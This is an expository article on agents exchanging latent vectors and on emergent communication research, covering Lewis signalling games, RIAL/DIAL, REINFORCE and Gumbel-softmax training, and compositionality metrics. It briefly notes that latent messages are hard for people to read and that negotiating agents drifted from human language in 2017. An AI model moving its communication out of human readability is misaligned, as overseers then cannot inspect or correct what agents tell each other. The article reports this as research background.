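# Structured latent representations as a shared language between AI agents

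## What a language between machines is

A language between machines is a code that lets one AI agent act on what another has observed or computed. An agent is a program that takes in observations, may send and receive messages, and acts or answers. A message is anything one agent produces and another takes in. Many current systems split a job among several agents. One might draft a plan, another criticise it, and a third write the code. Most of these agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, and they exchange messages in ordinary human language.

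A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers (vectors) and computes with those rather than with words. A latent representation is the vector or set of vectors that holds what the network has computed about an input. The proposal is to let agents exchange latent representations instead of text, and to give these representations a structure. A single code would describe the same thing in general or specific terms ("a vehicle", "a red van with a flat tyre"), and it would cover images and sound as well as words.

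Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposed an early version, a graph of linked vectors that he expected to be more expressive than natural language and easier to compute with. Bennis and Lahlou (2025), in *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML*, propose a related idea from wireless engineering, in which agents would learn abstractions from several kinds of sensor signal, combine them, and develop their own languages. They suggest arranging concepts by generality in lattices, ordered structures in which "van" would sit below "vehicle". Both texts outline research programmes, and neither demonstrates a working language.

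The systems built so far are narrower. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen methods for passing internal vectors from one model to another. These methods are mostly meant to save the time of writing and rereading text and to keep detail that the text would drop.

### Three separate questions

A signal from the American Revolution separates the issues well. In David Lewis's version, from his book *Convention* (1969) and retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a sexton knows whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, respectively. Paul Revere looks at the belfry and either goes home or rides out with the right warning.

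One question is whether the receiver can use the message. Paul Revere could use the lantern signal because he and the sexton shared the code. A second question is whether different models can share a code. A rider from a town that had no part in the arrangement would see the same lantern just as clearly but learn nothing from it. A third question is whether people who watch the exchange, like a villager at her window, can understand it.

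Text does tolerably well at conveying a message to its receiver, working across different models, and being readable by people, so these criteria are easy to confuse. Vectors don't meet all three at once. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), which surveys agents that developed their own codes, warns that messages are hard to decode by simple inspection even where researchers are confident that the agents are really communicating. Liu, who is broadly sympathetic to latent messages, still counts readability as the decisive advantage of natural language. Another survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), sorts the aims of the field into faithful transfer of internal states, shared structures of thought, and exchange across model families and modalities. These aims cover the receiver and use across models, but not whether people can read the messages.

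### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis argued that a convention can arise without an agreement. It needs a recurring situation in which everyone does better by doing what the others do, and in which another shared pattern of behavior would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. This was his answer to the old puzzle of how the first language could rest on convention when people had no language in which to agree on one.

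His signalling game applies this to meaning. There is a set of states of the world, a set of messages and a set of acts, with one right act for each state. The sender sees the state and picks a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks an act. Both score 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. A sender's strategy *s* assigns a message to every state, and a receiver's strategy *r* assigns an act to every message. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, writes their joint score as an average over the states:

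u(s, r) = Σᵢ P(i) · u\*(i, r(s(i)))

P(i) is the probability of state i, and u\* is 1 if the resulting act is the right one for state i and 0 otherwise. A pair of strategies with u = 1 is a signalling system. Huttegger calls it "a simple conventional language" once a population plays it.

The smallest interesting case has two states, two messages and two acts. Drop the "staying home" option from the lantern story and let land and sea be equally likely. The sexton has four strategies, since he can also hang the same number of lanterns whatever he sees. Revere has four as well, since he can ignore the lanterns. That makes 16 pairs:

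| Sexton's strategy | One = "land", two = "sea" | One = "sea", two = "land" | Always "land" | Always "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one, sea: two | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Land: two, sea: one | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time, the same as guessing. The two that always fail matter most for machines. In both pairs, each player has a strategy that would always succeed with the right partner, but they fail because their strategies belong to different languages.

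In this sense, a language is a sender's rule and a receiver's rule that fit together. One lantern means "land" only relative to such a pair of rules. The definition is simple but exact enough to use for counting. Its signals have no parts or grammar, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers in ordinary conversation needn't agree on what action a statement calls for.

A high success rate is weaker evidence of a language than it looks. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes a case in which one state occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who ignores every signal and always performs the act for that state succeeds 90% of the time, even though no information has passed. With three equally likely states, a code that uses the same signal for two of them still succeeds two-thirds of the time.

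### How many codes there are

With *n* states and *n* messages, a signalling system gives each state its own message. The first state can take any of the *n* messages, the second any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, so there are n! equally good codes. That is 2 codes for two states, 24 for four, and 3,628,800 for ten. Extra messages increase the number. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) gives m!/(m − n)! codes for *m* messages, so ten states and twelve messages allow 239,500,800.

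If two pairs of agents each settle separately on a perfect ten-state code, with every code equally likely, the chance that they settle on the same one is 1 in 3,628,800. On average, two such codes agree on exactly one state, however many states there are, so a sender from one pair and a receiver from the other succeed one time in ten, no better than random guessing. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) starts from this difficulty. Without special measures, agents that did not train together can be expected to cooperate only if they happen to arrive at the same code.

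Agents can develop a shared code without reasoning about it. In the learning model of *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the signals start with no meaning, and the sender and receiver give them meaning by repeating whatever earned a reward. Which code they end up with depends on chance in the early rounds.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ran something close to the four-state game with simulated robots. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send the vehicle one of four symbols at each decision. They trained 25 pairs from different random starting points. Vehicles reached the goal 98.0% of the time with the observer they had trained with, but only 14.4% of the time across all 600 mismatched pairings.

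That is worse than the counting argument predicts, since reshuffled labels alone would leave a score of about 0.25. The best hand-written controller that uses no messages scores 0.242, so vehicles did worse with signals from an unfamiliar partner than that controller does with none. Pairs trained without any messages scored lower still, at 0.000. The best alignment Chauhan and Bera could construct recovered at most a quarter of the loss. A four-line dictionary would have recovered all of it if the codes differed only in their labels, so trained codes seem to differ in other ways too.

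The n! argument assumes that no code stands out, and Lewis saw that this assumption can fail. He suggested that you could warn others of quicksand by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest, without any prior arrangement. Huttegger objects that the passer-by must already see a scarecrow as standing for a person, which is part of what needed explaining. The objection seems right if the question is how the first language arose. It has less force for language models, because they all start from human writing and so already have much in common before they communicate. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough to align their internal vectors.

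### One sentence through a language model

To process the sentence "The kettle is hot", a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. If each word is one token, the sentence has four tokens.

Next the model looks up each number in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding. This lookup doesn't depend on context, so "hot" in "a hot topic" starts with the same embedding as "hot" in the sentence about the kettle.

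The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Inside a layer, a step called attention lets the vector for "hot" draw on the vectors for "The", "kettle" and "is". After enough layers, the hidden state at "hot" can represent something closer to "this kettle is at a high temperature" than to the dictionary meaning of "hot".

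Attention needs two more vectors per token in each layer, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder and the value like its contents. The layer compares a query from the current token with the keys of the tokens so far, and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them.

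In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the four-token sentence yields four embeddings, 128 hidden states (one per token per layer), and a cache of 128 keys and 128 values. If the keys and values are as long as the hidden states (many models use shorter ones), the cache holds about a million numbers.

Suppose one agent writes this sentence and another reads it. For each token, the writer uses its latest hidden state to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one entry. If "hot" gets 60% and "boiling" gets 35%, and the writer picks "hot", the reader receives the word but not the probabilities. A single token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits by Liu's figures, although a longer message can express the doubt in words ("hot, possibly boiling").

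The reader receives the text but none of the writer's vectors, so it has to compute everything again. It splits the text into its own tokens, looks up its own embeddings, and builds its own hidden states and cache. Its vector for "hot" may look nothing like the writer's, but this does no harm because the two models only have to share the written word. People settled the meaning of "hot" long ago, and both models learned it from human text. In Lewis's terms, people had already chosen one of the n! codes.

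Latent communication, the exchange of embeddings, hidden states or KV caches without turning them into text, skips that step and loses this shared convention. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) shows what the receiver takes in instead:

E = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), h₁, …, h_L, e(xⱼ)]

The e(x) terms are ordinary embeddings of the receiver's own prompt, ending with a marker that opens the latent passage. The *L* vectors h₁ to h_L are hidden states from the sender's last layer, and the final embedding is a closing marker. These hidden states are a different kind of vector from the embeddings the receiver's first layer normally gets, so a small trained adapter rescales and processes them first. Without it, the receiver would still accept any list of 4,096 numbers as an input vector but might not be able to use it.

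### Formats and protocols

Agents already have many standards for exchanging data, but a shared format doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing by the same word. JSON, the most familiar one, is a text format that arranges data as named fields, such as {"object": "kettle", "state": "hot"}. Any program with a JSON reader can recover the two fields, but the rules of JSON don't specify whether "hot" starts at 60 degrees or at 100. An agent could even swap "hot" and "cold" in everything it sends, and every message would still be valid JSON.

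A transport protocol does a different job from a language. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Semantic Networking* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes how new protocols such as the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) define the way agents discover one another, register and exchange information. An MCP message specifies the capability the sender invokes, the data and their type, and the results returned. *SILP Protocol* (2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted standard, points out that these protocols leave the encoding of meaning to whoever implements them. Its own solution uses only text, not a model's internal vectors.

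The term "protocol" can be misleading because researchers who train agents to develop codes often use it for the learned code itself. IBM's *What is AI agent communication?* also uses it broadly, to include the syntax and semantics of messages.

Warren Weaver divided the communication problem into three levels in his 1949 book with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Bennis and Lahlou revive this division. The technical problem is whether the symbols arrive intact, the semantic problem is whether they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the receiver then behaves as intended. Formats and transport protocols deal with the technical problem. For example, an A2A message could carry a hidden state as a list of 4,096 numbers and deliver every digit correctly to a model that can't use them. Lewis's game combines the semantic and effectiveness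 problems, because the receiver's act is its only test of meaning.

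## Emergent language: how agents trained together come to share a code

A signal works only if the sender's rule for producing it fits the receiver's rule for interpreting it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to achieve this fit through written standards, repeated games between robots, joint training of neural networks and, most recently, the human text from which language models learn.

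### Codes written in advance

The simplest way to give agents a shared code is for people to write one down and every programmer to follow it. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, as the first practical attempt to do this with messages labeled by purpose. The label is called a performative. A sender uses "tell" to change what the receiver believes and "achieve" to change its goals. With the content "the door is open", a "tell" message informs the receiver that the door is open, while an "achieve" message asks the receiver to get the door open. The idea comes from speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of how people promise, order and request things by speaking.

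KQML's original specification didn't define the performatives. Researchers later defined them in terms of what the sender and receiver believe and want. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, judged that attempts to standardise agent communication on KQML had failed. Developers understood its basic parts differently, and *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) suggests that the lack of formal definitions was a cause.

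The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents tried to fix this in the early 2000s with a stricter standard, FIPA-ACL. It attached conditions to each performative, based on the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, an agent that informs another of something should believe it. The receiver can't check the sender's beliefs, so the conditions bind only developers who choose to follow them.

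Performatives also fix only the type of a message, not its subject. Like JSON, they don't define when a kettle counts as hot. For that, two programs need a shared list of defined terms, called an ontology. Every new subject needs new entries, which every developer has to adopt. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) says FIPA-ACL stayed mostly within academic and defence projects because these ontologies were complex to manage and its encodings were wordy. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) credits the classical languages with reliable messages that machines can read and verify. Where developers all followed the standard, this gave them an advantage that later approaches struggled to match.

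### Robots that name what they see

In the Talking Heads experiment by Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels, robots look at objects in a common scene through digital cameras and invent their own names for them. Steels took inspiration from Wittgenstein's "language games", small exchanges in which words get their meaning from what people do with them, as when a builder calls for a slab and an assistant brings it.

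Each robot keeps its own list of words, and a word that succeeds in a round gains strength. Suppose six of ten robots call a red square "bolo" and four call it "miva". A robot that uses "bolo" will more often meet a partner that understands it, so "bolo" becomes more common with each round and "miva" less common. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) recounts how a common dictionary eventually emerges this way without direct outside control. According to *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018), the robots take turns as speaker and hearer, and they also develop the categories that the words stand for.

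*A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) describes the general method. Each game usually involves two agents, but over a long series of games the whole population settles on the same communication system. Changing partners matters because a word that only two agents understand keeps failing with everyone else. Researchers first applied the games to names, then to concepts such as colours and spatial relations, and then to grammar. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents these stages as three waves.

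People still scripted the robots' exchanges and wrote the rule for strengthening words. Boldt and Mortensen (2024) note in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* that simulations without deep learning tend to have strong built-in biases, which narrow the range of languages that can emerge. Even so, the robots' language bore little resemblance to a natural one, according to *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016).

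### Neural networks that learn to signal

*Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications and finds that research on emergent language surged between 2016 and 2018. Researchers had begun to replace hand-written agents with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The networks start with random weights, so their first signals mean nothing.

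In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained agents on an old riddle. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and puts him in a room with a light switch. The prisoner can see how the last visitor left the switch, and he can flip it. He can also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. A correct announcement frees everyone and scores 1, a false one kills everyone and scores −1, and the agents score 0 if nobody makes one in time. The switch is the prisoners' only channel, and it carries one bit. Even with four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible strategies by Foerster and colleagues' formula.

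"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares two ways of learning. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), each agent estimates the reward to expect from each action and each message, usually picks the best, and corrects its estimates afterwards. Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) also uses gradients to train the sender through the receiver. Backpropagation computes how much a small change to each weight in a network would raise or lower the error, and training then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. DIAL lets agents send real numbers instead of bits during training, so backpropagation can continue from the receiver's error, through the message, into the sender's weights. The sender learns which way to change its message, whereas a RIAL sender learns only from the reward that followed.

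After training, DIAL agents go back to one-bit messages, and any number above zero counts as "on". Foerster and colleagues prepared the agents for this by adding random noise to the channel during training, which they found essential for success. The noise makes in-between values unreliable and pushes the messages towards two extremes.

With three prisoners, all versions of RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds. After the second day, a visitor only needs to know whether one or two different prisoners have been in the room before him, because a third would already have ended the game. The code uses "on" and "off" for those two cases.

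In a harder game, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the digit the other sees. Each can send the other four useful bits, one at a time, and needs all four because three bits can distinguish only eight of the ten digits. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal performance, while RIAL agents failed to learn.

The reason is a deadlock that also appears in Lewis's game. If Paul Revere ignores the lanterns, all of the sexton's strategies score the same, so the sexton has no reason to prefer one. Foerster and colleagues work through a similar case in which the reward is +1 or −1 depending on what both agents saw and what the receiver did. Until a code exists, the average reward for every message is zero, so a sender that learns from reward alone can't tell which message is better. The gradient in DIAL also depends on what the receiver saw and did,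 so its contributions don't cancel out.

RIAL and DIAL both had help that agents not trained together wouldn't have. Agents learned much faster when they all used copies of one network, which does much to match the sender's rule to the receiver's. In the four-prisoner riddle, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. DIAL also needs access to the receiver's internals during training. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, agents are separate only if their channel is discrete, because a continuous channel turns them into a single large network.

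Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus kept the continuous channel after training. Their system, CommNet, combines the agents' hidden vectors and feeds the result back to each agent. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), they tested it on a lever game. Each round draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each agent knows only its own identity. All five choose a lever at the same time, and their score is the number of different levers pulled divided by five. Random choices would average about 0.67. CommNet scored 0.94 with one training method and 0.99 with another.

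Vectors like these solve the task but are hard to interpret or reuse. In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out that real networks often have limited bandwidth and carry discrete signals, constraints that most of the early systems ignored. They say both problems led researchers towards codes made of symbols.

### How a sender learns to choose symbols

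A discrete channel blocks the gradient from the receiver back to the sender. Suppose a sender gives symbol A a probability of 0.6 and symbol B 0.4, and always sends the more probable one. If B rises to 0.41, the receiver still gets A, so its error doesn't change. The error's slope with respect to the sender's probabilities is zero except where the chosen symbol switches, and there the error can jump. If the sender draws its symbol at random instead, backpropagation can't pass through the draw.

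One solution, an algorithm called REINFORCE, learns from the reward and needs no gradient from the receiver. The sender draws a message *m* for the target *t*, the receiver acts, and both get a reward *R*. Training compares *R* with a running average *b* of earlier rewards and moves the sender's weights φ in the direction

(R − b) · ∂ log p(m | t) / ∂φ

The second factor is the direction that makes the chosen message more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction when the reward is above average and in the opposite direction when it is below. Suppose the sender above draws B, the receiver picks the right image, *R* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. If the weights are just the two symbols' scores, one step of size 1 raises the probability of B from 0.40 to about 0.55.

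Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained agents to play a referential game with photographs. In a referential game, a sender describes a target and a receiver must pick it out from distractors. Each round of this one used two images, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars. The sender saw both images, knew which was the target, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the images in random order and had to pick the target. The only training signal was whether it chose correctly. After training, the agents picked the right image 99% to 100% of the time.

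Reward gives the sender less guidance as messages get longer. A sender with a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of 14 symbols has 10^56 messages to choose from, and each round it receives a single number as the reward for the one it sent. The receiver is also learning, so a message that failed in an earlier round might work in a later one.

The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the hard choice with a blend of symbols during training. It takes the probability p_k of each symbol *k*, adds random noise g_k to its logarithm, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

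w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k) / τ) / Σᵢ exp((log p_i + g_i) / τ)

The noise comes from a formula, g = −log(−log u), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. This makes each symbol have the highest score exactly as often as its probability requires. A lower temperature τ makes the blend sharper. For the same sender, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, random numbers of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B give a message that is 31% A and 69% B when τ = 1, and 2% A and 98% B when τ = 0.2. Every step is smooth, so the gradient can pass through.

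A blend can carry much more information than a symbol, though, and agents that train on blends may come to depend on the extra information. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) found that success dropped by up to 20% when such agents had to switch to real symbols. They avoided this with a "straight-through" version, in which the sender transmits only the top symbol, B in this example, but training computes the gradient as if it had transmitted the blend. That gradient is slightly wrong by design, but after 400 updates its direction was less than 90 degrees from the true one more than 99% of the time, which is usually enough for learning to make progress.

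Their game was harder than the earlier one. The receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, and the sender never saw the other 127. Messages could have up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The agents reached 95.65% success in one setting. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method, although it did better when messages had only one symbol. With the straight-through method, agents also learned faster when messages were longer. Havrylov and Titov hadn't expected this, because a larger space of messages ought to be harder to search.

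*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) extended the same approach beyond picture games. Its agents move around a simulated two-dimensional world and can utter a symbol at every time step. Their streams of symbols developed a definite vocabulary and syntax. When the agents couldn't use symbols, they pointed at things or guided each other instead.

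Both ways of learning are still used. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) lists 34 main studies, of which 16 use the straight-through method and 11 use REINFORCE.

### What the codes turned out to be like

The agents in the image game seemed at first to have learned something like nouns. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 human categories such as weapons and mammals. The match was far from perfect but better than chance. One sender design used only two symbols, which corresponded roughly to living and non-living things.

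Names alone can't account for the scores, however. If each of the two symbols named a kind of object, and the kinds split the images evenly, both images would be of the same kind in half of all pairs. The receiver would have to guess in those cases, so it would succeed at most 75% of the time. With ten names, the limit would be 95%. The agents scored 99% with two symbols and 100% with ten, so the symbols must also have depended on how the two images compared, as a signal for "the brighter one" would.

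Bouchacourt and Baroni confirmed the suspicion in a 2018 experiment, described in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. They trained agents on the same photographs and then tested them on patches of random visual noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols didn't stand for concepts like "cat" or "apple".

Changing the game can remove some of these shortcuts. In another version, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the two agents different pictures of the same kinds of object, so the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. This made comparing brightness much less useful. The agents still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, and their symbols matched human categories a little better.

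Teaching the sender some human labels helped more. Lazaridou and colleagues alternated the game with a task in which the sender named objects. They then replaced the receiver with people, who saw the word for the sender's symbol and chose between two images. Most of the images didn't show anything the sender had a label for. People chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, all ten people who saw "dolphin" chose an image of the sea.

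Kottur and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2017, with objects that have attributes such as colour and shape. An obvious code has one symbol for blue and another for round. Such a code is compositional, meaning that it builds the meaning of a message from the meanings of its parts. The agents had trouble finding it, though they could succeed without it. According to the same 2020 survey, it emerged only when the researchers sharply cut the number of available symbols and took away one agent's memory. Researchers have several ways to measure how compositional a code is.

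Some differences from human language arise more simply, because the agents don't face the same pressures as people. People use short words for things they mention often, because speaking takes effort. In 2019, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents on inputs that varied in frequency much as words do, and the agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. The training didn't penalize long messages, which are easier for a receiver to tell apart.

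That explanation covers most of these results. Rewarding success selects for any code the receiver can use, and agents develop further features only if the game rewards them. Human-like features do sometimes appear without such a reward. The survey also cites Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), who found that agents' codes tend to divide up meanings as simply as the task allows, as human languages do.

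### From pairs to populations

Two agents can communicate without sharing a code. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) gave one agent a fruit and the other two tools, and the pair had to decide which tool suited the fruit. Each agent played both roles over time. They communicated usefully, but they used different codes for the same meanings depending on which agent had the fruit.

Graesser, Cho and Kiela studied when such private codes merge, in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019). Their agents play a symmetric game in which each has only part of the information and needs the other to solve it. Each agent's reward includes its partner's, which raised the success rate significantly. Adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared code where two would have kept separate ones. This is probably because one partner can learn the other's habits, while in a group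 each extra code gives everyone more to learn. When the researchers brought separate communities of similar size into contact, the agents developed a mixed code simpler than either original, much like the pidgins and creoles that arise where human languages meet.

These results support what Steels found with his robots. A population can settle on one code if its members keep meeting, but that doesn't help an agent from outside the population. The shared code also doesn't have to be human-like, since a whole group can share the same shortcut.

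Most experiments in the field are small, which limits what they can show. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues built a version of the image game with thousands of distractors, and agents could still play it successfully. But according to Bailey and colleagues, most of the interesting recent results come from models with fewer than 6 million parameters (adjustable weights), often in simple symbolic environments. They warn that conclusions from such experiments may not generalise.

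### Language models start with a shared language

Pretrained language models learn their shared code from human text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* gives the example of a buying agent that writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!" to a shop's agent. The message needs no performative, a label marking it as a request, because the receiver has learned to recognise requests from text in which people make them. The receiver can also ask what "item 66A" refers to. Natural language therefore avoids much of the work that made KQML and FIPA-ACL hard to extend, but it lacks their precise definitions.

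The two agents never have to train together, either. Chen and colleagues emphasise that language models can adapt to new tasks and teammates with little extra training, and they attribute the recent interest in these models partly to the trouble emergent codes had generalising and scaling. Human language can also help smaller agents that learn by reward. Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) trained agents to produce and interpret descriptions of their observations in language that people had defined. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reports that these agents coped better with new partners than agents with an emergent code did. A human supervisor can also read such messages directly.

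This narrows the role of emergent language, and its researchers have changed their case for it. Peters and colleagues write that much of the field built on the theory that models trained on fixed collections of text would stay limited in reasoning and communication. In 2026, Bailey and colleagues acknowledged the models' "extraordinary success" and made a different argument for the field. A model trained on human text is poorly suited to studying why a neural network would come to describe the world in combinable symbols at all, because its training data already shows how people do it. Progress on that question has been piecemeal. In 2024, Boldt and Mortensen found many studies of single features of human language, but none that tried to make a whole humanlike language emerge.

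Bailey and colleagues also suggest that emergent codes might be safer, because language models learn to produce likely text, which can be false, whereas cooperating agents succeed only if their messages are informative and true. Cooperation does reward such messages, but only about what the receiver needs for the task. The agents that could discuss visual noise were informative in that sense, yet a person who read their symbols as names would have been misled. The incentive also weakens when agents compete, and Bailey and colleagues note that communication is then less likely to emerge.

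Language models can drift from their shared language if training rewards only task success, as Facebook's negotiating agents did in 2017. Designers can also choose to replace that language with latent communication, but then they must again find a way to match the models' codes. Liu rates twelve latent communication methods on how well they work between different models. Nine get the lowest of three ratings, and the two that get the highest both require additional training.

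## Compositional structure in machine codes

If objects come in four shapes and four colours, there are 16 kinds of object. A holistic code gives each kind its own message, and the parts of a message mean nothing by themselves, so a newcomer has to learn 16 pairings of object and message. In a compositional code, messages get their meaning from their parts, so the newcomer only has to learn one symbol for each shape and one for each colour, or 8 pairings. With a hundred shapes and a hundred colours, a holistic code requires 10,000 pairings and a compositional code requires 200.

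Human languages use both compositional and non-compositional codes. *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (Ohmer, Duda and Bruni, 2022) contrasts "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", which share no parts, with "filled red circle", "red circle" and "circle", where leaving out a word makes the description more general.

Compositional codes are rare among all possible codes. With four symbols and two-symbol messages, the sixteen kinds of object have 16! possible codes, about 21 trillion. Only 1,152 of them (2 × 4! × 4!), or roughly one in 18 billion, use one position for shape and the other for colour. If two pairs of agents each found one of these codes, the codes would probably still differ, so structure alone doesn't let agents from different pairs understand each other. It could make an unfamiliar code much quicker to learn, though. A learner who knows that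 the code is compositional can work it out from five well-chosen examples, compared with fifteen for a holistic code. Four of the five show every shape and colour once, and the fifth shows which position carries the shape.

A common argument is that compositional structure makes a code shareable. Compositional codes should let agents describe combinations they have never encountered. New agents should also learn these codes more easily, so the codes should last when new agents replace old ones. But neural networks have no built-in assumption that a code is compositional, so each of these claims needs testing.

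### Measuring structure

The standard definition of compositionality allows any rules for combining the parts. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, object that even very opaque codes satisfy this definition. They use a stricter one, "naïve compositionality", in which each symbol refers to exactly one element of the input, whatever other symbols appear with it. Trained codes often meet this stricter definition only partly, so researchers score how closely they meet it.

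The most common score of compositionality is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects have similar messages. It is calculated by finding the distance between the meanings and the distance between the messages for every pair of objects, then correlating the two sets of distances. A simple distance measure is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two strings differ.

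Suppose there are two shapes and two colours, each numbered 0 or 1. Code A maps the objects (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) to aa, ab, ba and bb, in that order. Code B maps them to aa, bb, ab and ba.

| Pair of objects | Distance between meanings | Distance in code A | Distance in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
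| (0,1) and (1,0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Code A's distances match those of the meanings exactly, so it scores 1. Every column has a mean of 4/3. For code B, the products of the paired deviations from the mean sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5.

Code B isn't a jumble, though. Its first symbol gives the colour, and its second is "a" if the two numbers are equal and "b" if they differ. A score that looks at each position separately gives it some credit. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced one called positional disentanglement. It measures whether the symbol in each position carries information about one attribute and no other:

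posdis = (1/L) · Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁ʲ) − I(sⱼ; a₂ʲ)] / H(sⱼ)

*L* is the number of positions, and sⱼ is the symbol in position *j*. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits the symbol gives about an attribute. a₁ʲ and a₂ʲ are the attributes the symbol gives the most and second most information about. Dividing by the symbol's entropy *H*, the total information it carries, keeps the score between 0 and 1. In code A, each symbol gives one bit about its own attribute and none about the other, so the code scores 1. In code B, the first position scores 1, and the code's average is 0.5 because the second position scores 0. Knowing only whether two numbers match gives no information about either number.

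*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) notes that positional disentanglement assumes a fixed order. Chaabouni and colleagues built a small code that is systematic without one. Its objects have two attributes with four values each. Each symbol from 0 to 3 always stands for one value of the first attribute, and each symbol from 4 to 7 for one value of the second, but the order varies, as in "0 0 4" and "1 4 1". The code scores only 0.43 on positional disentanglement but a perfect 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, a variant that counts symbols and ignores their order.

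One of Kharitonov and Baroni's codes scores even lower. It sends two symbols, the difference and the sum of the two attribute values, and both wrap around like the hours on a clock. With three values per attribute, changing one attribute alters both symbols, while changing both attributes alters only one. The code therefore scores 0 on positional disentanglement and −1 on topographic similarity, the lowest possible, although two lines of arithmetic generate it. A low score can mean that a code is disordered or that it has a kind of order the score doesn't measure.

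### Teaching a code to new agents

The claim that compositional codes are easier to learn has good support. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) used a referential game with 32 objects, in eight colours and four shapes. They wrote one perfectly compositional code and made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects. The shuffled codes distinguish the objects just as well, but their topographic similarity averages 0.13. New neural-network listeners learned the compositional code much faster than the shuffled ones.

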